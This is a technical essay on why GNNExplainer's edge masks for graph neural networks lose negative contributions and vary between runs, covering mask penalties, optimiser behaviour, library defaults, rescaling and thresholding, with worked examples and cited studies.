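
cos(a, b) = Σₑ aₑbₑ / ( √Σₑaₑ² · √Σₑbₑ² )

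The similarity equals 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when no edge has a nonzero score in both lists or when the positive and negative products cancel. Averaged over the nodes of the test graph, the similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998. When the explained class was red, edges from blue neighbours got the same near-zero scores as edges from gray neighbours. The similarity was also 0.998 in a version with red, blue and green nodes.

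A mask is unlikely to reach that figure by chance, because almost all the nodes are gray and so most edges come from gray neighbours. For a node with one red neighbour and nineteen others, a mask that gave every edge the same score would reach a similarity of only 0.22.

The settings favoured the theory. He and Mishne turned the entropy penalty off, cut the size penalty coefficient α to 0.001 and raised the learning rate to 0.5, fifty times PyTorch Geometric's default, so that the masks would converge. They also set the threshold ε equal to α, because the size penalty pulls every edge down with a slope of α and may outweigh a slightly positive gradient. Gray edges had gradients very close to zero, and without the penalty their mask values would have stayed near where they started. The experiment therefore confirms what the best mask looks like in the setting of Proposition 4.1, but it does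 not show that a default run of 100 steps reaches that mask.

### Reading the similarity scores elsewhere

He and Mishne also tested a harder task, Infection, which is related to the toy epidemic. Each random graph has 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and the network predicts each node's distance from the nearest infected node, in six classes from zero to five or more steps. The network has four layers with ReLUs, so the proof for one linear layer does not cover it. The network reached perfect accuracy on the test graph. The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.847.

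Whether 0.847 is high depends on the fraction f of edges that have positive gradients. A mask that gives every edge the same score, whether 1 or one half, has a similarity to Positive Gradients of exactly √f, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale. Random scores between 0 and 1 reach about 0.87 × √f on a large graph. If 72 per cent of the edges had positive gradients, a uniform mask would match GNNExplainer's 0.847 without distinguishing between edges.

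For this reason, He and Mishne include a full mask and random scores in their comparisons. The relevant quantity is GNNExplainer's margin over the full mask. A similarity of 0.847 alone does not show that the mask came close to 0 on the negative edges.

The training settings are another reason for caution. On Infection, GNNExplainer ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. Adam moves a logit by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a logit that starts at 0 can move only about 0.3, which takes its mask value to 0.57 or 0.43. A mask with just those two values, correctly assigned, would reach 0.847 if a little under 60 per cent of the edges had positive gradients. The result is consistent with a mask that has begun to sort edges by the sign of their gradients, but it is much weaker evidence of where the sorting would end.

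The tests on real data cover a wider range. He and Mishne trained 120 networks, one for each combination of three architectures, five depths (one to five layers) and eight datasets. The architectures were graph convolutional networks, attention networks and graph isomorphism networks, the last of which add up messages and pass the sum through a small neural network. Five datasets involve classifying nodes in citation networks or university websites, and the other three involve classifying whole graphs that represent molecules, proteins or sentences.

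The worked example is a paper in the citation network Cora, which a two-layer graph convolutional network classifies by subject. On this example, GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients have a similarity of 0.957. A mask that keeps every edge would be just as similar to Positive Gradients if 92 per cent of the edges had positive gradients. That share is plausible in a citation network, since papers tend to cite others on their own subject. The fewer negative edges there are, the less such a comparison can show about how an explainer treats them.

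He and Mishne interpret the similarity seen across the datasets as a sign that GNNExplainer is insensitive to the size of the gradients. They suggest this may be why plain edge gradients beat GNNExplainer in some earlier comparisons on real data.

Some of the 120 networks were also weak. On the Texas website data, accuracy ranged from 24 to 65 per cent. Three of the attention networks for whole graphs scored exactly 50, which was chance level on the measure used. An explainer can still describe a network that makes wrong predictions, but a network at chance level may give every graph nearly the same score, leaving little to explain.

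The two-colour benchmark is the strongest evidence here that GNNExplainer deletes negative edges, because it has many edges that the mask should remove and an exact answer for each. The real data mainly show that this can also happen in larger networks.

### When the gradient changes sign

Proposition 4.2 applies only to edges whose gradient keeps one sign, so He and Mishne checked how common such edges are. They lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, recomputed the gradients at each step, and counted the edges whose gradient ever changed sign.

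In node classification, the proposition's condition failed for only a small percentage of edges, which rose slightly as the networks became more nonlinear. In graph classification, where networks label whole molecules or sentences, it failed for almost every edge.

The task may not be the only reason. The graph classifiers also used layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation, and averaged all the nodes at the end. Rescaling makes the effect of one message depend on the size of the others, so it could well cause sign changes, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the task's. The count of sign changes also gives a gradient that wobbles around zero the same weight as one that swings from strongly positive to strongly negative.

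A change of sign does not always prevent a negative edge from being deleted, and it can mean two different things. If a message crosses the same edge in two layers, the score can contain both the edge's weight ω and its square ω². The table compares two such edges. Both add 1 to the score when present at full strength, so occlusion gives them the same value.

| | z = 3ω² − 2ω | z = 3ω − 2ω² |
|---|---|---|
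| Gradient at ω = 1 | +4 | −1 |
| Gradient at ω = 0 | −2 | +3 |
| Occlusion | +1 | +1 |
| Best weight | 1 | 0.75 |
| Positive Gradients score | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the score dips and then climbs as the weight rises from 0 to 1, so the best weight is at one end of the range, and occlusion shows which end. In the second case, the score peaks at a weight between 0 and 1, so Positive Gradients wrongly discards the edge.

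For most of the networks, He and Mishne found more changes of the first kind, from positive at full weight to negative at lower weights. An edge with a single change of this kind still has a best weight of 0 or 1, so the mask cannot show that it is negative. This helps explain how GNNExplainer could resemble Positive Gradients even where the proposition fails.

They also suggest that training may still discard the edges whose gradient is negative at full weight, because the penalties favour small masks with values near 0 or 1. The second edge in the table shows that this does not hold for every edge. Training starts near ω = 0.5, where that edge's gradient is +1, so the prediction loss would raise its weight. How the weight changes at that point depends on the gradient near 0.5, which Positive Gradients does not use.

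The argument is therefore a proof for one linear layer. For node classification, its main condition nearly holds for each edge considered separately, although edges may still interact. For graph classification, the argument is at best a rough guide, and a negative occlusion score measured at full edge weight no longer guarantees a mask value near 0. An edge that lowers the model's output at full weight might raise it at half weight, and the best mask would then keep part of that edge. The user would see a positive mask score for an edge that, at full weight, counts against the prediction.

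### The range and the objective

The only property of the sigmoid that these proofs use is that it keeps mask values between 0 and 1. With another function that does the same, such as the rescaled hyperbolic tangent (1 + tanh m)/2 or clipping values to that range, the best mask for the five-edge node would still be 1, 1, anything, 0, 0. Replacing the sigmoid with one of these might change how training proceeds, but it would not bring back the missing negative contributions.

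If mask values could range from −1 to 1, minimizing the same loss would give the two negative edges a weight of −1, because reversing their messages would make them support the prediction. The masked score would be 4 and the probability 0.982. The mask would then show the sign of each edge's contribution but not its size, since the +2 and +0.5 edges would both still have a weight of 1. Without any bounds, the prediction loss would have no minimum, because larger weights on the positive edges would always lower it. The lower bound of 0 therefore makes negative edges indistinguishable from irrelevant ones, and the upper bound gives strong and weak positive edges the same weight.

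Whether the best mask deletes negative edges depends on the loss as well as the mask's range. A different loss could reward reproducing the original score of 1.0, for example (Σ ωₑcₑ − 1)². The full graph, with all five edges at 1, would then be a perfect solution, and removing the negative edges would not lower the loss. But a mask of 0.5 on the +2 edge and 0 elsewhere reproduces the score equally well, and a size penalty favours it over the full graph. In the linear network, the penalty rules out negative edges altogether, because each one adds to the penalty itself and requires extra weight on positive edges to offset it.

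Negative contributions are lost because mask scores can't go below 0 and the objective improves when negative edges are removed. An analyst can still recover them by training a second mask for the opposite class, since in a two-class network the edges that oppose one class support the other. Training a single mask longer or more accurately only moves the scores of negative edges closer to 0. With a sigmoid, the scores never reach 0, and the small positive value that remains depends on how training moved the logit.

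## Why mask values pile up at 0 and 1 or stay near one half

Training stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the mask is near its best values. The loss, the optimiser and the starting values determine how far each logit has moved by then, and therefore the final scores.

### The update of one logit

Plain gradient descent changes a logit m by the learning rate η times the downhill slope of the loss. Since m affects the loss only through the mask value ω = σ(m), that slope is a product. One factor is the slope of the sigmoid, ω(1 − ω). The other is the slope of the loss with respect to ω, which has one part for each term of the objective:

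change in m = η · ω(1 − ω) · [ g − α + (β/|E|) · m ]

The first part, g, is the rate at which the prediction loss falls as the edge's weight rises. In the linear two-class network, g equals (1 − p)c, so it has the same sign as the edge's contribution and shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

The other two parts come from the penalties, whose slopes He and Mishne derive in an appendix. The size penalty pushes every mask value down with the same force, α. The entropy penalty has slope −log(ω/(1 − ω))/|E| with respect to ω, where |E| is the number of edges in the average and log(ω/(1 − ω)) is the logit m. Minimising the entropy penalty therefore pushes each logit further from zero, and the push inside the brackets grows with its distance from zero.

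When training starts on the five-edge node, every mask value is one half and p is 0.622. The pull g is then 0.755 for the +2 edge, 0.189 for the +0.5 edge, −0.189 for the −0.5 edge and −0.378 for the −1 edge. The default size penalty of 0.005 is small compared with any of these, and the entropy penalty has no effect yet, so the edges' contributions almost entirely determine how the mask values first change.

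### Saturation

The factor ω(1 − ω) is largest at m = 0, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.105 at m = 2 and 0.0066 at m = 5. For the same gradient with respect to ω, a logit of 5 therefore changes about 38 times more slowly than a logit of 0. The same is true at −5, so a saturated edge's mask value hardly changes in either direction.

This matters when an edge's role changes during training. In the two-layer example with nodes u, w and v, the edge w→v helps the prediction only if the edge u→w has a mask value above one third. If u→w saturates near 0 before the mask value of w→v has risen, it recovers slowly even after its pull turns positive. Its low mask value also weakens the pull on w→v, because the message w→v carries must first pass through u→w.

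Saturation also hides differences between logits. Logits of 0 and 1 give mask values of 0.500 and 0.731, but logits of 5 and 6 give 0.993 and 0.998, which round to 0.99 and 1.00 at two decimals. With plain gradient descent and a constant pull, a large logit grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the training time adds about 0.69 to it. An edge with four times the pull of another ends up with a logit only about 1.4 higher, and the sigmoid reduces this gap to a difference in the third decimal place.

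Differences between mask values can disappear altogether near 1. PyTorch normally stores numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision any logit above about 17 gives a mask value of exactly 1, so the edges that the mask keeps become tied. The format can represent much smaller differences near 0, so the edges that the mask deletes stay distinguishable in principle.

The sigmoid is responsible for the slowing and for the lost differences, but the objective sets the direction of travel.

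### The tipping point

Consider an edge with almost no effect on the prediction, so that g is close to zero. (PyTorch Geometric sets an edge with exactly zero gradient to 0, so the case concerns edges with a very small one.) Only the penalties act on it, and they balance where

m = α|E| / β

Each edge's mask value starts at random. If it starts below this tipping point, it moves toward 0, because the size penalty outweighs the entropy penalty or both push it down. If it starts above, the entropy penalty outweighs the size penalty and pushes the value toward 1, even though the edge doesn't help the prediction.

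With PyTorch Geometric's defaults, the tipping point is 0.005|E|, and the starting logits have a standard deviation of √(2/N) for a graph of N nodes. We can use these two numbers to calculate how many irrelevant edges start on the wrong side of the tipping point. The table counts each undirected edge of the larger graphs twice, once in each direction.

| Nodes | Edges | Tipping point (logit) | Tipping point (mask value) | Irrelevant edges that start above it |
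|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.51 | 48% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 26% |
| 30 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 12% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.73 | almost none |

So this is a problem for small graphs, including most drug-like molecules. In a 20-atom molecule, about a quarter of the irrelevant edges would drift towards a high importance score.

DIG uses the same learning rate and number of steps but sets both edge penalty weights to 0.001. Its tipping point is therefore |E|, 200 times as high as PyTorch Geometric's. Even with five edges, the penalties would push a logit up only if it started above 5. An irrelevant edge that PyTorch Geometric may report as important will almost always drift down in DIG.

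Edges that matter also have tipping points, at (α − g)|E|/β. PyTorch Geometric drops the irrelevant edge of the five-edge node after the first step, which leaves four edges in the entropy average. The tipping point of the +0.5 edge is then about −0.74. In a graph of six nodes, about one in ten starting values is lower than that, and the entropy penalty then outweighs the prediction term and drives the edge's mask value towards 0, even though its contribution is positive. The tipping point of the +2 edge is about −3, and random starting values are almost never that low.

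The entropy penalty becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so close enough to either end it outweighs any finite gradient from the prediction term. Every mask made up only of zeros and ones is therefore a local minimum of the full objective, whichever edges it keeps. A graph with 40 edges has about 10¹² such masks. Most are hard to reach from a start near one half, but an edge with a weak gradient from the prediction term can easily settle at the wrong end.

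He and Mishne reach a milder conclusion. They argue that the entropy penalty "merely accelerates" the movement towards 0 or 1, because it has zero slope at one half and the first step determines which way it then pushes. This holds for an edge that starts at one half, the average starting value, and roughly holds in large graphs, where starting values are close together and the entropy force on each edge is weak. In a small graph, individual edges start far enough from one half for the penalty to determine the direction.

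A PyTorch Geometric user, joaquincabezas (2021), published a modified example for Cora, commenting that the fixed size weight did not work as intended for neighbourhoods of 10 to 100 edges. The modified example sets α to 5/(N + 40), where N is here the number of edges in the neighbourhood. This gives 0.1 for 10 edges and 0.036 for 100, instead of 0.005. The tipping point rises from 0.05 to 1.0 for 10 edges and from 0.5 to about 3.6 for 100, so far fewer irrelevant edges would start above it. This fits the user's remark that the change helps with stability and conciseness, although the post gives no measurements.

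### Adam and the flat mask

Users often get a mask in which every edge scores around one half, even though everything so far points towards masks full of zeros and ones. The main reason is that the libraries do not use plain gradient descent.

Adam keeps two running averages for each logit, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the logit by the learning rate times the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second. If the gradient is steady, its size cancels out and that ratio is 1 or −1. Steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.001 therefore both move the logit by the learning rate at each step.

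A hundred steps at 0.01 therefore move a logit by about 1. From a start at 0, that takes the mask value to about 0.73 or 0.27, so a default run ends well before saturation. These are rough figures, not strict limits, because steps get longer if the gradient grows during training and shorter if it shrinks.

The next table shows approximate calculated values for the five-edge node, with every logit starting at exactly 0 and PyTorch Geometric's default penalties.

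| Contribution | Best mask | Plain gradient descent, 100 steps at 0.01 | Adam, 100 steps at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Plain gradient descent barely moves the mask, but it puts the edges in the right order, with distances from one half roughly proportional to their contributions. Adam separates the positive edges from the negative ones much more clearly, but its mask values no longer reflect the sizes of the contributions. It even puts the +0.5 edge slightly above the +2 edge. As the network becomes more confident, the prediction term's gradient weakens for both edges. This shrinks the total gradient for the +2 edge, so Adam's steps get shorter, but for the +0.5 edge the growing entropy term more than compensates, and the steps get longer.

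In practice, differences in the starting values would outweigh that small reversal. In a six-node graph, the starting logits are widely spread, and Adam then raises the logits of both positive edges by about the same amount, so which edge ends up with the higher score is nearly random. Adam could therefore produce the insensitivity to gradient size that He and Mishne observed, even in a run that never gets near the best mask.

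Adam also changes how the penalties affect an irrelevant edge. If only the size penalty acts on the edge, the gradient is small but steady, so Adam lowers the logit at the full rate. DIG's weight of 0.001 therefore lowers the logit almost as far in 100 steps as PyTorch Geometric's 0.005 would. By shifting the tipping point, the weight affects whether a logit rises or falls far more than how fast it moves.

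The effect is large near the tipping point. In the molecule with 40 edges, where the tipping point is a logit of 0.2, two irrelevant edges with starting logits of 0.3 and 0.1 have initial mask values of 0.57 and 0.52. The same kind of calculation gives mask values of about 0.83 and 0.23 after a default run. The first irrelevant edge then scores higher than either positive edge in the table above.

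Saturation slows Adam less than it slows plain gradient descent, because Adam divides each update by the size of the logit's past gradients, which also shrink. But with its usual settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps. In a run of a few hundred steps, the large early gradients still dominate that average, so updates to a saturated edge's logit become small.

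### One edge, many scores

The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly estimates how far any mask can move. The table applies this estimate to settings that researchers and libraries have used, for a logit that starts at 0.

| Settings | Learning rate | Steps | Approximate reach of the mask values |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GNNExplainer*, shortest run | 0.001 | 100 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| *GNNExplainer*, longest run | 0.001 | 300 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
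| He and Mishne, Infection | 0.003 | 100 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| PyTorch Geometric, DIG and DGL defaults | 0.01 | 100 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| joaquincabezas, Cora | 0.01 | 200 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| He and Mishne, two colours | 0.5 | first 10 | 0.007 to 0.993 |

A strongly positive edge could thus score 0.52, 0.73, 0.88 or 0.99 for the same graph, network and contribution, because its mask value also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the penalties. Scores from two studies are not comparable unless these settings match, and a score of 0.7 from a default run may be the highest that run could reach.

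Two of the rows have some evidence of the values actually reached. According to comments in joaquincabezas's code, relevant edges end training at around 0.9 and irrelevant ones at around 0.1, close to the calculated 0.88 and 0.12. This is one user's rule of thumb, so it supports the calculation but does not prove it. He and Mishne chose a rate of 0.5 to help convergence, which also suggests that slower settings do not reliably reach such values.

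The settings in the original paper look the most restrictive. Scores in a narrow range can still be in the right order, but noise from the starting values can disturb it. The paper describes computation graphs of fewer than 100 nodes. At 100 nodes, the starting logits have a standard deviation of 0.14, assuming the same initialisation as in PyTorch Geometric. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the logit of an edge that supports the prediction has risen by about 0.1, and that of an edge that opposes it has fallen by about 0.1. The opposing edge of a given pair still has a 16 per cent chance of scoring higher because it started higher. After 300 steps, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. The choice between the shortest and longest runs in the paper's range could therefore matter a good deal, even though both masks would look flat.

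A mask can also stay flat for reasons that longer training would not fix. Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025), in *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, got nearly uniform edge scores on graphs from a particle detector and suspected that redundant edges, as well as poor optimisation, were the cause.

### How much explanations vary between runs

If starting values matter this much, two runs on the same prediction should often disagree. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement for five explainers in *GNNX-BENCH*. They ran each explainer with three random seeds on the same trained network and compared the ten highest-scoring edges from each run by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both selections divided by the number in either. GNNExplainer was the least stable method on five of the six datasets.

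They also compared explanations of a graph convolutional network with explanations of three other architectures trained on the same data. The table shows both tests' results beside those for RCExplainer, the most stable method overall, which trains one model to score edges across a whole dataset.

| Dataset | Average edges per graph | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
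|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Mutag | 20 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.37–0.42 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |

A similarity of 0.18 means that two runs share about three of their ten edges, and 0.80 means that they share almost nine. Chance explains part of the high figure for AIDS, because two random selections of ten edges from a graph with 16 would already share about six. GNNExplainer's similarity falls steadily down the table as the graphs have more edges. Chance probably accounts for a fair part of the lower figures too, because graph sizes vary within each dataset and any two selections from the smallest graphs must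 overlap heavily.

Changing the architecture alters RCExplainer's explanations much more than changing the seed does, as it should for a method that describes a particular network. For GNNExplainer, the two changes make nearly the same difference, and on AIDS and Proteins the figures are identical to two decimals. GNNExplainer's top ten edges depend so heavily on the random start that switching networks adds little further disagreement.

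Kosan and colleagues attribute the variation to the non-convex loss, which lets different seeds reach different solutions. They also found that the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations stayed steady even as the edges changed, and concluded that many explanations of similar quality exist. This could explain the variation without an optimisation fault, because several masks can be equally good when edges contribute equally.

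A second set of measurements gives some support to that reading. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) ran GNNExplainer five times per prediction and measured the distance between the sets of six top-scoring edges. The average distance was 4.39 on Tree-Grid and 4.78 on Mutag. If the distance counts every edge that appears in only one of two sets, replacing one edge adds two to the distance, so a little over two of the six edges changed from run to run. For PGExplainer, which trains a small network to predict the masks, the averages were 1.38 and 3.42.

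The paper then added a term to the loss that makes the network's internal representation of the explanation match its representation of the original graph. GNNExplainer's distance fell to 2.13 on Tree-Grid but only to 3.85 on Mutag. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) had already reduced the Tree-Grid distance to 2.21 with a simpler version of the same idea. Making the objective more demanding halved the disagreement on Tree-Grid, so much of that disagreement probably arose because many masks satisfied the original objective about equally well. On Mutag, where the improvement was smaller, the optimiser and the starting values may explain more of the disagreement.

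Changing the seed cannot distinguish these causes, because the random start affects the result in all of them. A more direct test would keep the starting logits fixed and vary the learning rate and the number of steps. If the top edges stopped changing as training continued, the earlier disagreement would have come from stopping too soon. If longer runs from different starts still disagreed but reached the same loss, the prediction would have several equally good explanations. If their losses also differed, some runs would be stuck on the wrong side of a tipping point.

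## How a negative contribution is reported as a positive score

After training, every edge has a logit that may be positive or negative. Software then converts the logits into scores, and often into a picture, before a user sees anything.

### The sigmoid and the zero point

The sigmoid turns a logit of −2 into a mask value of 0.12, so the user sees a negative number as a weakly positive one. The sign "flips" only in this sense. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so it preserves the ranking of edges. An edge with a logit of −2 still ranks below one with a logit of 0 and above one with a logit of −3.

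The sigmoid gives a score of 0.5 to an edge with a logit of 0, which training has pushed neither up nor down. A reader who takes 0 to mean "no importance" and 1 to mean "full importance" will think this edge matters a good deal. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would recover the sign of the logit, which is not the sign of the edge's contribution.

The next step can make negative edges look more important than irrelevant ones. PyTorch Geometric applies the sigmoid and then sets the scores of uninvolved elements to exactly 0. In the five-edge node, this includes the irrelevant edge because it has no gradient. The table shows what happens to the edges in a default run, using the approximate values calculated earlier for Adam.

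| Contribution | Logit | Mask value | Rescaled for drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 0 | set aside | 0 | 0 (not drawn) |
| −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| −1 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The picture would show two strong edges and two weaker ones, and omit the irrelevant edge. A reader would naturally take the weaker edges as minor support for the prediction, although both count against it.

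### Rescaling and colour

The last column of the table comes from the drawing code in PyTorch Geometric 2.7.0. The code subtracts the lowest score from all the scores, divides by the new highest score, drops every edge at or below 0.0000001 and shades the rest from white to black. The lowest-scored edge therefore disappears, whatever its score. If the irrelevant edge were missing from the example, the −0.5 edge would disappear instead, and the −1 edge would fall to 0.02 and be almost invisible.

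Rescaling also hides how much the mask changed during training. Scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a mask that has barely changed can appear to separate edges as sharply as a saturated one. If all the scores are equal, the code divides zero by zero and draws no edges.

One fault in the drawing code does reverse the ranking. When Graphviz draws the picture, the code writes each shade of grey as a two-digit hexadecimal number. If the number has only one digit, the code adds the missing zero on the wrong side, so 7 becomes 70, or 112 in decimal. The fault affects rescaled scores between about 0.94 and 1. The +2 edge should be nearly black, at 7 on a scale from 0 to 255, but it is mid-grey, and an edge at 0.94 is almost white. The alternative, NetworkX, uses transparency and avoids the problem.

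Other rescalings have similar effects. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies GNNExplainer to graphs whose nodes are the steps of a language model's written reasoning. To make mask values easier to compare across graphs, it divides each one by the average for its graph and treats results above 1 as above-average importance. But a node can score above 1 even if training lowered its mask value. Suppose one step has a mask value of 0.9, another 0.2 and eight others 0.05. The average is 0.15, so the second step scores 1.33, although its logit is −1.4.

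A colour scale could show which contributions are negative if the scores kept their signs. Netgraph, a plotting library, uses a two-sided colour map centred on zero when the edge weights include both positive and negative values. When all the weights are positive, it starts the scale at zero and uses only one side of the map. Mask values are always positive, so they get the one-sided scale.

### Thresholds

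Many users keep only the highest scores, so they never see the full mask. PyTorch Geometric offers a "topk" option, which keeps a chosen number of elements, and a "hard" option, which applies a fixed cut-off. In the five-edge node, a cut-off of 0.5 keeps the two positive edges and makes the negative edges indistinguishable from the irrelevant one. Keeping the top three edges would add the −1 edge, the strongest evidence against the prediction, to the explanation.

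Thresholding can also change the prediction. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, using a synthetic graph with 80 small "house" shapes attached to a larger network, where a node's class depends on its position in a house. They reduced GNNExplainer's masks to small subgraphs and ran the GNN on them. The predicted class changed in 19 per cent of cases overall, and in 66 per cent for nodes at the top of a house when the subgraph had six edges. A likely reason is that the GNN still receives part of the message from each low-scored edge during mask training, but not after thresholding.

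The size of the subgraph also affects how much of the known answer it contains. When Himmelhuber and colleagues enlarged it from six edges to 20, that share rose from 0.65 to 0.98 for top nodes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for shoulder nodes. They note that benchmarks usually set the size from the known answer, which a user with real data doesn't have. They recommend checking whether the final subgraph still gives the original prediction, and moving on to the next best explanation if it doesn't. This check is more likely to catch a missing positive edge than a missing negative one, because removing negative evidence usually leaves the predicted class unchanged.

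### Averaging the two directions of an edge

Libraries often store an undirected edge as two directed ones, each with its own logit. A picture of an undirected graph needs one score per edge, and averaging is an easy way to get it. (Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, write GNNExplainer's mask as a symmetric matrix, which has the same score in both directions.)

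If the two logits are +2 and −2, the mask values are 0.88 and 0.12, and their average is 0.50. The edge then has the same score as one that training never moved, although it has a strong effect in one direction.

Edge rankings can also depend on whether scores are averaged before or after the sigmoid is applied, because the sigmoid preserves the order of individual scores but not always the order of their averages. For example, if one edge has logits of 5 and −1 and another has logits of 1 and 1, averaging the logits gives 2 and 1, so the first edge ranks higher. Averaging the mask values gives 0.63 and 0.73, so the second edge ranks higher.

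### Reading the mask before the sigmoid

One apparent remedy is to skip the sigmoid when reading the scores. In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) trained a node mask with PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer and used its values before the sigmoid as each neighbour's importance, to avoid saturation among the high scores.

This restores the differences that saturation hides between high scores, but the gain is small in a default run because the logits stay near 0, where the sigmoid is nearly linear.

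Llorente and colleagues tested six explainers on three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The models were two-layer graph convolutional networks (GCNs) and graph attention networks (GATs), with and without self-loops. For each node, the team ranked its neighbours by importance, deleted them in steps of 10 per cent and recorded how the prediction changed. They summarised each curve by the area under it, using four metrics:

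- Loyalty is the share of nodes that keep their predicted class when the most important neighbours go first. Lower is better.
- Inverse loyalty is the same share when the least important neighbours go first. Higher is better.
- Loyalty probabilities is the average absolute change in the predicted class's probability when the most important neighbours go first. Higher is better.
- Inverse loyalty probabilities is the same change when the least important go first. Lower is better.

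The table compares GNNExplainer with a saliency map, which scores a neighbour by the size of the gradient, on Cora with self-loops.

| Metric | Better | Saliency map, GCN | GNNExplainer, GCN | Saliency map, GAT | GNNExplainer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | lower | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Inverse loyalty | higher | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Loyalty probabilities | higher | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
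| Inverse loyalty probabilities | lower | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In networks with self-loops, GNNExplainer had the best loyalty on all three datasets and both architectures, and the best or equal best inverse loyalty. Llorente and colleagues conclude that gradient methods do better on the probability metrics, but their results for networks with self-loops support this only when the least important neighbours are removed first. When the most important neighbours are removed first, GNNExplainer does as well or slightly better.

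One suggested explanation is that mask training gets stuck in local minima when no neighbour has much influence. Another possible explanation is that GNNExplainer ranks neighbours with negative contributions at the bottom, so the inverse tests delete them early. In the five-edge node, deleting the −1 edge leaves the predicted class unchanged, which improves inverse loyalty. But it also raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, and the probability metric counts this rise as an error because it uses absolute changes. Recording the direction of each change would show which explanation is right.

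These results cannot show whether reading the mask before the sigmoid helped. All four metrics use only the order of the neighbours, which the sigmoid preserves, so the values after the sigmoid would have given the same results unless saturation created ties.

Using raw logits can create a new ranking error. The post-processing function in PyTorch Geometric has a setting that skips the sigmoid, but it still gives uninvolved elements a score of exactly 0. This is the lowest possible mask value, but it is higher than any negative logit, so an edge that the network never used would outrank an edge with a logit of −1.

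Llorente and colleagues' procedure avoids this error because it ranks only neighbours with nonzero scores. But some neighbours with a score of zero also affected predictions. In GCNs without self-loops on Cora, deleting every neighbour to which GNNExplainer gave a nonzero score left 61 per cent of predictions unchanged, while deleting all the neighbours left only 17 per cent unchanged. The team attributes the difference to missing gradients, and reading the mask at an earlier stage cannot remove it.

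### What a negative logit means

A negative raw logit may belong to a negative edge, an irrelevant one or a weakly positive one, so it is not safe to read it as evidence against the prediction. This ambiguity comes from the size penalty, which He, Mishne and their co-authors show in an appendix can outweigh the prediction term at the first training step.

For node masks like the one that Llorente and colleagues used, PyTorch Geometric's default size penalty is an average with a weight of 1.0, ten times the weight of the entropy penalty. Together, the two penalties push down the logit of a node with almost no effect if it is below 10, however many nodes there are. Logits start close to 0, so nearly every irrelevant node ends up with a negative logit.

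The size penalty also lowers the mask logits of some helpful nodes. With 40 nodes, its weight is 1/40, or 0.025, per node. If the masked graph gives the predicted class a probability of 0.98, a node in the linear network must add more than 1.25 to the score for its mask logit to rise from 0.

The size of a negative logit doesn't separate these cases either. In the earlier calculations, an irrelevant edge in a molecule ended at a logit of −1.2 (a mask value of about 0.23), while the −1 edge of the five-edge node ended at a logit of −1.0. Another irrelevant edge in the same molecule started slightly higher and ended at +1.6, so a positive logit doesn't prove that an edge supports the prediction.

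A user of Spektral, another GNN library, ran into this problem. In *Problem using GNNExplainer*, gonzalo-menendez (2023) posted raw masks in which 16 of the 28 edge values and all six feature values were negative. The user guessed that negative meant less important and asked whether the network was ignoring all of the features and most of the edges.

All six feature values in the mask were negative. Applying the sigmoid to them gives between 0.44 and 0.50, so the masked network still received nearly half of every feature. Spektral's default settings may explain why all six were negative. The size penalty is 0.1 for features and only 0.0005 for edges, so it pushes feature values towards the negative much more strongly.

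The edge values may have meant even less. Spektral's maintainer doubted that any gradient could reach the edge mask with the type of layer the user had chosen. The 28 values average 0.02 and fall on both sides of zero, much as random starting values would. The user then tried a standard graph convolutional layer and reported "similar all-negative results". The maintainer explained that an outside contributor had written the explainer, and the thread ended without anyone interpreting the signs.

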